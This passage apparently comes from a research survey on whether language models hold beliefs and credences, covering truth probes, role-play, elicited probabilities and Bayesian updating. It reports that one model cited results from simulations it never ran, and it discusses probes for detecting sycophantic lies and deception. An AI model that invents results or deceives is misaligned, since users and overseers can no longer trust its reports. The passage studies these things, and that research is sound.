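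The experiments with users are harder for the narrator reading to explain, since nobody in the prompt says that the claim about knuckles is false. Its defenders can reply that the correction comes from other narrators in the training data, or from a habit of correcting users acquired in fine-tuning. But the simplest form of the first reply predicts that a model would not absorb a claim that its training documents reject. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make models treat it as true. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic 100 metres. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents were labelled as fiction, and the models used the claim to predict that Sheeran would easily beat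 a user in a race. The models did not simply retain what their sources vouched for, nor did they carefully track the truth.

### An experiment to separate the readings

A better test would use a fact the model knows well and a narrator who gets it wrong. Suppose the narrator of a story says death cap mushrooms are harmless, while a character, Anna, correctly believes they are deadly. After the story, the user mentions having picked real death caps and asks whether to cook them. A capable model should advise throwing them away.

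Researchers would fit a reality router on other stories and check that, in this one, it makes the model answer "harmless" to questions about what is true in the story. They would then add the router's directions at the end of the user's question about dinner or, in a separate run, remove them. The value slot would not work here because it is used for every frame.

| Change at the user's question | If the reality frame holds the model's own view | If it holds the narrator's view |
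|---|---|---|
| Add the reality router | The model still advises throwing the mushrooms away | The advice shifts towards cooking them |
| Remove the reality router | The advice becomes unreliable | The advice stays the same |

If the router fails the check within the story because the model still describes death caps as deadly there, that failure would already be evidence against the narrator reading.

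The test should measure the model's advice as well as its one-word answer about the mushrooms. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown objects to Ben. Directions that completely controlled which colour the model reported had no effect on whom it assigned the object to; other directions controlled the assignment. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, but in both models an intervention could change the colour the model reported without fully changing the colour it reasoned from.

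Even if the results favour the narrator reading, the model might still have a view of its own in another representation, one that stays at "deadly" whoever is narrating and that guides the advice. The closest existing work on this is Sturgeon, Africa and Black's *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, and used truth probes to score false statements that the character would have believed, for instance that light travels through an invisible aether.

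Fine-tuning a model on answers given in character raised the scores of the characters' false claims by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The model played the characters convincingly but defended the false claims only 14% of the time when challenged. A more intensive method, which trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook and on its self-descriptions, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time.

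These results suggest that something in the model stays fairly stable when the speaker changes, which the narrator reading alone does not explain. The stability is only partial, because for all 15 characters, even a prompt to play the part raised the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed relative to similar falsehoods the character would have rejected. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, likewise found that preceding sentences often shift the output of truth probes even when those sentences should make no difference. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test whether changing the probed representation would change the model's advice or reasoning.

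A stable representation could still be a summary of what reliable writers say about death caps. Researchers could test this with facts that no writer has stated but that the model can work out, such as the sum of two random seven-digit numbers. A narrator would give the wrong sum, and the user would then ask for help with a task outside the story that requires the correct sum. If the same representation matched the correct sum and guided the model's work on the task, a summary of other people's claims could not explain the result.

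## Probes that separate true sentences from false ones

Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to check whether a role-playing model had taken on its character's beliefs. A truth probe converts the activations a sentence produces, usually at its last token, into a score for whether the sentence is true. If the score reflects what the model itself takes to be true, it is fairly direct evidence of propositional belief. Researchers have disputed whether it does almost since the first probes appeared.

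### Two ways to fit a truth probe

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell collected about 6,000 short statements, roughly half true and half false, on six topics such as animals, cities and companies. They ran the statements through OPT-6.7B, an open model from Facebook, and trained a probe to output numbers near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The probe was a small neural network, not a linear map, and its only input was the model's activations. When they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, its accuracy was high.

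Burns and colleagues had proposed a method without labels in 2022, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It uses pairs such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat". Someone's credences in the two should sum to 1, so CCS looks for a probe whose scores do. Write p(x⁺) for the score of the affirmative sentence and p(x⁻) for the score of its negation. In the form that Schouten and colleagues give, the quantity to minimise over N pairs is

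L = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − p(xᵢ⁺) − p(xᵢ⁻)]² + (1/N) Σᵢ min{p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)}².

The first term is the consistency loss. A probe could make it zero by giving every sentence a score of 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises scores near 0.5.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
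| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The CCS loss is always lower when a sentence and its negation score 0.99 and 0.01 than when they score 0.6 and 0.4, however unsure the model is, so the scores are not credences. At best they show which sentences the model accepts outright. Swapping the two scores leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers also need outside information to determine which end of the scale means "true".

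Burns and colleagues reported that their probes were more than 80% accurate on many datasets, and slightly more accurate on average than the models' own answers. This raised the possibility that a model could represent a sentence as true while answering that it was false.

### Adding the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's data included statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein refitted the probes on LLaMA 30B, a larger model, and added negated sentences to the test. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Random guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy was this low even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

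A probe could get this result by detecting whether the names in a sentence belong together. It would correctly give "Paris is in France" a high score and "Paris is in Japan" a low one, but it would also give "Paris is not in Japan" a low score, although that sentence is true. A probe that detected only this would get every negated sentence wrong, so the actual probes had probably found a mixture of things.

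CCS did no better on pairs of simple facts and their negations. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers tested, the non-linear version had learned to detect which sentence in each pair contained the negation. A probe that gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one has zero loss. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activation of each group, but the correction was not enough for these probes.

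### Other properties that pass for truth

Researchers can easily add negations to their data, but removing every other property that correlates with truth is harder. To label a sentence, they have to know whether it is true, which rules out claims like "humans have free will" and "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins". Among settled claims, nearly all the true ones are also widely accepted and easy to verify. A probe that detects "most Westerners believe this" will therefore score about as well as one that detects truth. The two probes would disagree about truths that most people reject, which is where a reading of the model's own view would be most useful.

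CCS needs no labels, so it can use claims whose truth is unsettled, but many things besides belief are coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of truth at some other possible world. Truth in the Sherlock Holmes stories would behave in much the same way, since "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories and its negation is false.

The property "true and easy to verify" is a less perfect substitute for truth. Nobody can verify whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, so both the claim and its negation lack the property, and the pair would incur a loss of 1. But CCS also penalises genuine uncertainty here, since a model that gave each sentence 0.5 would incur a loss of 0.25. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses part of this problem with probes that sort statements into true, false and neither, and compares several methods on 16 models.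 With a third category, a probe doesn't have to label the star claim true or false, but this does not show whether the other two categories record the model's own verdict or someone else's.

### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Accuracy and coherence each fail as a sole test, so Herrmann and Levinstein combine them with uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the decoded scores should be right where we would expect the model to know the answer. The probe should score "Paris is in France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. We require this because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and false beliefs would rarely do that. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to start similarly, by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things such as whether it is raining. The requirement doesn't extend to disputed questions in economics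 or philosophy.

Coherence requires a probe to treat logical combinations and rewordings consistently. If it labels "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also label the sentence that joins them with "and" as true. It should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup". If the scores differed, there would be no good answer to what the model believes about the cup.

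Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so a probe fitted to sentences about cities must also work on "Seven is larger than two". Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason for this requirement, which is that they want to read a model's beliefs on questions for which nobody has labels. A model that stored truth differently for each subject might still track it, but would have no single representation of truth for a probe to find.

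Use means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to output, as a believer would. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become more likely to choose the newspaper. Use is a requirement because beliefs guide action, and it is the hardest requirement to test. A model that aimed to deceive would also benefit from true beliefs, so its statements need not become more truthful as its beliefs improve.

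### Negation in newer models

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a linear probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured AUROC, the chance that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

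The probes from layer 4 onward were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, as a detector of matching names would. This problem disappeared in the middle layers, where a probe trained on sentences without the word "not" still classified negated sentences well.

The researchers also compared two directions in the activations that separate true sentences from false ones. Adding "not" reverses the separation along the first direction but doesn't change it along the second. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the second for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the second accounted for more than the first. This fits a model that first computes whether the names match and processes the "not" later. Herrmann and Levinstein had probed late layers,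 so depth can't fully explain the earlier failure, but their model was older and their probes were of a different kind.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reworded a whole dataset at a time and trained a new probe on each version. The non-linear probe trained on negated statements did as well on them as the original probe had on the original statements. They conclude that the negation failure lies in the trained probe and not in the model's representations. But a probe that detects matching names would also pass this test, because when every sentence contains "not", retraining only has to reverse the probe's sign. Coherence requires one probe to handle sentences with and without "not", so the middle-layer results of Poulis and colleagues are better evidence.

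Even the retrained probes performed worse under other rewordings. Typos, French and Spanish translations, and the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have") all made true and false statements harder to separate. In tests on exam questions, this happened even for questions the model answered correctly. These changes don't alter the meaning, so here the models' representations themselves are not fully coherent.

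### New subjects and harder questions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested uniformity, meaning whether a probe works across subjects, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe fitted to any one of these worked well on the others. But "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in the story. A probe that scores it like "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" may be detecting what is correct to say on the subject rather than what is true of the world.

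The probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on a dataset where the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies in this dataset because such statements broke the pretence. A probe that tracked truth whatever the prompt would have ranked every pair backwards by these labels, giving an AUROC near 0. An AUROC of 0.55 therefore means that the prompt had removed nearly all the separation between true and false statements.

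A probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on each of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But to do well on the dishonest-person data, this probe has to score false statements higher than true ones. It therefore can't be tracking only truth about the world, and might be closer to tracking whether a statement is appropriate to its context. It was also tested only on the kinds of data it had trained on, whereas uniformity is supposed to let a probe read beliefs in new domains.

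Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the questions harder. One kind of sentence read "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe fitted to lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted to the longer lists, so the hidden states contained information that the first probe missed. Probes also did poorly on sums with two or three operations. The researchers did not check whether the model could do these sums, so the probes may have failed only because the model couldn't do them.

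### Contexts that say otherwise

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether truth directions in Gemma 3 27B are stable in the way a person's view can be when they hear a false claim repeated. They fitted a probe to yes-or-no questions paired with right and wrong answers, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

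The direction might have represented which answer to give rather than which answer was true, so the researchers refitted the probe with correctly labelled opposite-day examples included. The new direction still worked under that prompt but not in longer conversations. In one, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Basic science questions kept roughly the right scores, but on questions about the conversation's subject, the false answers came to score as factual. The model had not written this conversation, but the researchers replayed it as though it had.

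In another test, the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, and the scores swung back and forth as it switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a change of belief, and it would be odd for a belief to reverse at every turn of a debate. The chakra conversation is stronger evidence that the scores can be wrong, because people dispute which answers about consciousness are factual.

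Science-fiction stories, including one about a civilisation inside the Sun, had much less effect. The direction therefore seems to depend on which statements the model has committed itself to in the conversation, and not simply on what the context presents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller shifts when they fine-tuned Llama to play historical characters, but their model, probes and method of inducing the role were all different.

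### All four requirements at once

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. They fitted linear probes to the residual stream and to single attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. They describe these probes as "controlled", which usually means comparing each probe with one fitted to a meaningless task, such as predicting random labels.

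Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, Mendozza and Søgaard steered the activations along the probes' directions, which reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate across models. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

People are not perfectly coherent either, so a moderate result on coherence doesn't rule out belief. But the early probes failed on coherence, which is much of what distinguishes an attitude towards a proposition from a reaction to the words of a sentence.

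Success on the four tests would mean most if a single representation passed all of them. In steering experiments by Ying and colleagues, directions specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general direction, which was the most uniform, slightly lowered its performance. A model could therefore contain several representations that each pass some of the tests, with none that passes all of them.

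Schouten and colleagues used steering to test something closer to the role of belief in reasoning. They gave Llama 2 13B premises such as "December is during the winter for New York", followed by a conclusion about when New York has its shortest days. When they shifted the premises towards "false", the scores of conclusions that followed from them fell by about ten percentage points, and the scores of conclusions that contradicted them rose. However, they measured these scores along the same direction they used for steering, and did not check whether the model's written answers changed.

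Mendozza and Søgaard argue that their results support attributing propositional attitudes to models on some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists count a state as a belief because of what it does, and minimal functionalists require only a few core functions. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general form of the inference, in which researchers list the functions of belief, look for an internal state that performs them, and conclude that the model has beliefs if they find one. The conclusion depends on which functions they list, and it is easier to reach when the list is short.

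### Labelling a sentence and labelling a context

Truth probes and the belief-state probes used on small transformers rely on similar regressions but very different labels. If a passage opens in the style of a flat-earther and ends with "The Earth is flat", the label for a truth probe would be "false", while the label for a belief-state probe would be a posterior over the hidden states of the process that generated the text.

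| | Belief-state probe | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | The whole passage so far | The sentence |
| The label | An ideal observer's posterior | 1 if true, 0 if false |
| What researchers must know | The process that produces the text | The facts |
| Label in this example | 0.998 for "flat-earther" | 0 |
| If an honest geographer writes the sentence by mistake | Still depends only on the words so far | Still 0 |

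If the Earth were flat, the truth label would change to 1, but the belief-state label would stay the same.

An output between 0 and 1 also means something different for each kind of probe. A belief-state probe is trained on graded probabilities, so an output of 0.7 is an estimate of the observer's posterior. A supervised truth probe is trained only on zeros and ones. If it is well calibrated, an output of 0.7 means that about 70% of the sentences with similar activations are true. The model could be certain about each of those sentences and wrong about 30% of them.

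### What a claim of lying presupposes

One aim of this research is to detect lies. Lying is, roughly, asserting something one believes to be false, usually to deceive. To show that a model said P but believed not-P, researchers need evidence that its attitude towards P conflicts with its statement.

A belief state over sources cannot supply the conflict between statement and belief that a lie requires. A model continuing the flat-earther's passage may write "flat" because it has tracked the writer perfectly. The sentence is false, but it matches the model's belief state. If the model happens to produce a word it had given a low probability, that is an unlikely draw rather than a lie. Only a representation of whether the Earth is flat could conflict with the statement that it is.

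Ying and colleagues try to establish such a disagreement by asking a model the same question twice. They first ask science and mathematics questions alone and treat the model's answers as its true beliefs. Then they add a user who claims relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and prefers some answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, they count the new answer as a sycophantic lie.

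But the model may have changed its mind. Suppose its credence was 0.7 in answer B and 0.3 in answer A, with no other options, and that experts on such questions are right 90% of the time. After an expert endorses A, its credence in A should be

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79.

Switching to A would then be honest.

Probes fitted to the other kinds of truth poorly separated these supposed lies from cases where the model kept its answer. In Llama-70B, the AUROC was 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods. The separation would also be poor if the model had come to accept the user's answer, because a good truth probe should then score that answer as true, just as it does when the model keeps an answer it accepts. A probe fitted to the sycophancy data itself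 worked well, but it may have detected that the model had switched answers, which doesn't show that the model believes the new answer is false.

To support the charge of lying, researchers would need to find that a representation meeting the four requirements still marks A as false when the model answers A. They could also check whether the model still uses B where the user's preference is irrelevant, such as in a later calculation that depends on the answer. Even this would not settle whether the model was presenting A as its own view, since an actor can say a false line without lying.

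## Asking a model how likely something is

Researchers can find out how strongly a person believes something by asking for a probability or offering a bet. They can do the same with a language model, without access to its activations. The resulting number is good evidence of a credence only if it estimates how likely the event is, rather than what is usually said in such conversations. It is better evidence if the model's choices also agree with it.

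### The probability of "yes"

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to calculate a model's credences from its next-token probabilities. Their first attempt equates the credence in a proposition *p* with the probability the model gives to "Yes" after the question "Is it the case that *p*?". This number is usually too low, because the model may agree in other words, such as "Indeed", or may avoid the question by replying that an AI language model cannot address such issues. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, as(p), and all the ways to dissent, ds(p), and define the credence as

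cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, other forms of agreement 0.1, forms of disagreement 0.15 and evasive replies 0.25. Its credence is then 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*" so that they can check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credences.

The definition doesn't guarantee that the credences in *p* and "not *p*" add up to 1, since each comes from its own question. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to explain why they should add up to 1. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both. One of the two is true (1) and the other false (0), so the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 in each would give a total of 0.5, which is closer to the truth whether or not *p* is true. A model that aims at the truth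 therefore has a reason to be coherent, but a model that only predicts text doesn't, because the people who wrote its training data contradict one another.

For a model that only predicts text, the formula gives a forecast of the current speaker's answer. If the question "Is it the case that the Earth is flat?" follows a flat-earther's passage, a good predictor will put a high probability on "yes". Hofweber and colleagues can accept this because they doubt that pre-trained models have beliefs. They think that fine-tuning a model for truthfulness, connecting it to a camera, or training it on text selected for being true could give it beliefs. If every answer in the training data is true, the forecast and the credence could be the same number, because the probability that the text continues with "yes" is also the probability that *p* is true, given what the model has learned.

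Training for truthfulness can also pull the two apart. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.7 in *p*, and its developers reward correct answers. If it says "yes" with probability *q*, its chance of being right is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*,

which is highest when *q* is 1. The system should always say "yes", and the formula would then give it a credence of 1. The probability of "yes" depends on how a model turns a belief into an answer as well as on how strong the belief is.

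Hofweber and colleagues call what they measure "revealed belief", and say their method will not work for a model that has learned to lie. So we cannot use the method to determine whether a model that adopts a user's wrong answer believes that answer.

### One number behind sixteen prompts

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder assume that any single answer is a noisy sign of a model's credence, so they ask about each unknown in 16 ways. They use 500 cases from each of three settings.

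| Setting | What the model reads | The unknown | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | A patient's profile from a US health survey | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to recommend screening |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | A game between AI models, as one ordinary player saw it | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
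| Survey experiments | What participants saw in two conditions | Whether the average outcome is higher in condition A | Which condition to prioritise in a follow-up |

Three of the prompts ask how likely the unknown is: one for a number, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges. The other 13 describe a decision for the model to make, and 12 of them also specify when to act. For example, one prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%. Another states that missing a case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. A third offers a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. With a credence of *z*, the bet is worth taking when 9*z* > 1 − *z*, or *z* > 0.1. All three prompts therefore call for the same decision.

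Smolin and Wilder's statistical model gives each case one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. For each decision *j*, the probability that the language model acts is given by

logit Pr(act) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) is log(*z*/(1 − *z*)) and βⱼ is positive. A higher *z* can therefore only make the model more likely to act. Without some restriction like this, the test would be empty, since a single number with enough decimal places can encode any pattern of answers. The statistical model also assumes that the numerical probabilities a model states are scattered around *z*, which fixes the scale of *z*.

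After fitting the α's and β's on some of the cases, they inferred *z* for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5, and for yes-or-no answers concordance equals the AUROC used for truth probes.

Smolin and Wilder tested three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. The highly capable models had AUCs between 0.8 and 0.95, and they summarize the best results as above 0.90. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate for settings and ways of stating the decision that were not used in the fitting.

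For these models, the single numerical probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.95, where chance is 0.5, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.905.

This doesn't show that the stated probabilities are the right size, because they set the scale of *z*. The decision thresholds are more informative. GPT-5.6 Terra began to act when *z* was close to the value its instructions implied, whether they gave a rule, costs or a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. They think even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though these are not necessarily probabilities.

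These results are evidence against the idea that a capable model just produces a plausible-sounding percentage, since the same number predicts what it decides in response to other prompts. They don't show that the number is accurate, because a model that judged every patient by an irrelevant feature could be just as coherent. A simple program that calculated a kidney-risk score and compared it with a threshold would also do very well on these tests.

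The model also doesn't need to store the number anywhere. Every prompt names the unknown and asks for reasoning before the answer, so the model could work out a similar number each time. To examine this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 produce five separate lines of reasoning about each case, then sampled five probabilities from each line. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between lines of reasoning. Answers from one line still helped predict decisions from another, but usually less well than answers from the same line. Some of what looks like the model's belief is therefore specific to one conversation.

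### What the model says mattered most

A model that can state how likely something is may still be wrong about why it made a choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this with invented choices between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. In the drug choices, each drug had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

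They then fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices, which gave every attribute a weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, efficacy adds 1.5 in favour of A and safety adds 2 in favour of B. The regression predicts that the model will choose B, with safety as the driver. The fitted regressions predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time.

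The second figure understates the accuracy of the models' reports. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its driver is a point in favour of that option, so a model that names a point in favour of its actual choice cannot match it. Among the choices that the regression predicted correctly, agreement could be as high as 61.0/80.4, or 76%. Many of the other mismatches occurred when the top two attributes were nearly tied. When Freedman and Toni calculated the driver from the option the model chose, disagreement was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

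Some of the disagreement is real, though. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the driver, and removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute.

They call what they found "superficial belief", a stable pattern in behaviour that the model can describe only to a limited extent. This is consistent with Smolin and Wilder's results, because the weights are about what generally helps patients, which makes them more like dispositional beliefs than a credence about one patient. A model might report that credence well without being able to say what produced it. But a model's explanation of a choice is, on its own, weak evidence of the beliefs behind that choice.

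### Checking the numbers against the rules of probability

Credences that break the rules of probability expose their holder to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 that a team will win should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does. If they also have a credence of 0.5 that the team will not win, they should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar in that case. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and only one can pay out, so this person loses 10 cents either way.

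Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They checked three rules. The probabilities of all the alternatives must sum to 1. A broader event, such as a score of at least 90%, must be at least as likely as a narrower one. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

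Filbry and colleagues conclude that stronger models can generally apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation to draw on across conversations. Coherence within one conversation is weak evidence that a model held a credence before it was asked, because a model that has just given an event a probability of 0.6 can calculate 0.4 for its negation. Comparing answers from separate conversations is a better test, but a strict one, because answers of 0.60 and 0.61 to the same question already make a Dutch book possible. The number of violations therefore doesn't measure how large the inconsistencies are.

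Smolin and Wilder's method tolerates such noise because it checks only whether a model's answers rise and fall together from case to case. This may partly explain why their results look so much more orderly. The two kinds of coherence also differ in principle. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent's choices can fit its stated beliefs even when those beliefs are not fully consistent as probabilities.

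Bayes' rule also requires that a credence not drift in a predictable direction as it is updated. In the coin game without swaps, the probability of coin A after one heads is 0.8. The next flip is heads with probability 0.68, which would raise the probability of A to 0.94, and tails with probability 0.32, which would lower it to 0.5. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each flip, is still 0.8. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies this requirement, called the martingale property, to a model that keeps reading its own outputs. The "internal beliefs" it tracks are the model's probabilities for each possible answer, so here too we need to ask when such a probability is a credence.

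Filbry and colleagues tested how models update probabilities in invented worlds with eight protein classes and six experiments. The prompt stated the prior probabilities and how likely each class was to produce each result. The models' posteriors were far from correct after only a few experiments without extended reasoning, but nearly exact with it. With extended reasoning, Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as successfully as an ideal Bayesian. In a harder version, computing the correct posterior required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers correctly identified this requirement, but when it couldn't run code, they sometimes included results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, its posteriors were again close to correct.

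These models can evidently do Bayesian calculations, but calculating from stipulated numbers does not necessarily mean changing their own credences. A student can work out the posterior in a textbook problem about urns without believing that the urns exist. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a norm of Bayesian updating applies to most language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that does not perceive anything. Filbry and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stating the evidence in the prompt, so the model only has to accept it for the purposes of the problem.

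A closer test of a model's credences checks them against its own priors and likelihoods. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that people and two language models reported about men and women with those calculated by Bayes' rule from their stated priors and likelihoods. Both models' posteriors were consistently too low, although the errors were small compared with the spread in people's answers. People's posteriors were typically too low for men and too high for women.

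Other apparent failures may come from the way researchers measure confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that supporting evidence raised the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, now old models, but conflicting evidence did not reliably lower it. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's average confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 when it received misleading working, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. But the researchers measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. If the misleading working led the model to switch answers, its reported confidence could rise even though its credence in the original answer had fallen, as Bayes' rule requires. To test whether conflicting evidence lowers confidence, researchers would need to ask about the same answer before and after presenting the evidence.

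A probability reported in a paper may also be the researchers' rather than the model's. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) calculates a posterior for a model's "belief state" from whether the model correctly answers a question about a fact and several related questions. This posterior is the researchers' probability that the model has a well-connected grasp of the fact, not the model's credence in the fact or a distribution over the hidden states behind a text. Smolin and Wilder's posterior for *z* likewise describes an observer's uncertainty about the model's credence.

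### A rating is not a credence

*Stories in Space*, by Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, describes a model's changing view of a story as a path through a space of beliefs. After each sentence, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate the story from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They took the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, and divided it by 10:

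y = (1/10) Σᵢ *i* · p(*i*).

In one story, the happiness score falls when the hero drops into a hole and recovers at the end when the hero rescues the creatures trapped there.

Linear probes predicted these scores from the activations at the end of each sentence, before any question about emotions appeared, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model therefore represents information about a story's emotional tone while processing it. Probing before the question is useful because the question itself can change the activations. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity during conversations. The ratings were only weakly related to probe scores from just before the question, and more strongly related to scores from just after it. Even a question about the length of the last reply shifted the probe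 scores as much as a question about the model's feelings did.

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the ratings by steering the activations. Steering towards sadness tended to raise anger and lower happiness, and steering towards one emotion generally had a larger effect on others with similar ratings. Steering a single layer with directions taken from the probes had little effect because later layers compensated, but steering seven layers at once worked.

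The paper defines a belief state as a probability distribution over a space of concepts, but the score is an average rating. As with the number sequences that Sarfati and colleagues studied, the centre of the distribution does not show how spread out it is. The score is 0.5 if the model gives a rating of 5 ("moderately happy") a probability of 1, and also if it gives 0 ("not happy at all") and 10 ("as happy as possible") a probability of one half each.

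The full distribution over ratings would still not be a credence that the story is happy, because the ratings measure how happy the story is. A score of 0.9 means that the story is very happy, not that some proposition is 90% likely to be true. Researchers could get a number closer to a credence by asking the model, halfway through the story, how likely the hero is to escape from the hole. The rest of the story would show whether the hero escapes, so the model could be wrong. Researchers could then check whether the activations that predict this number also affect how the model would bet on the ending.

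### A posterior over a traveller's preferences

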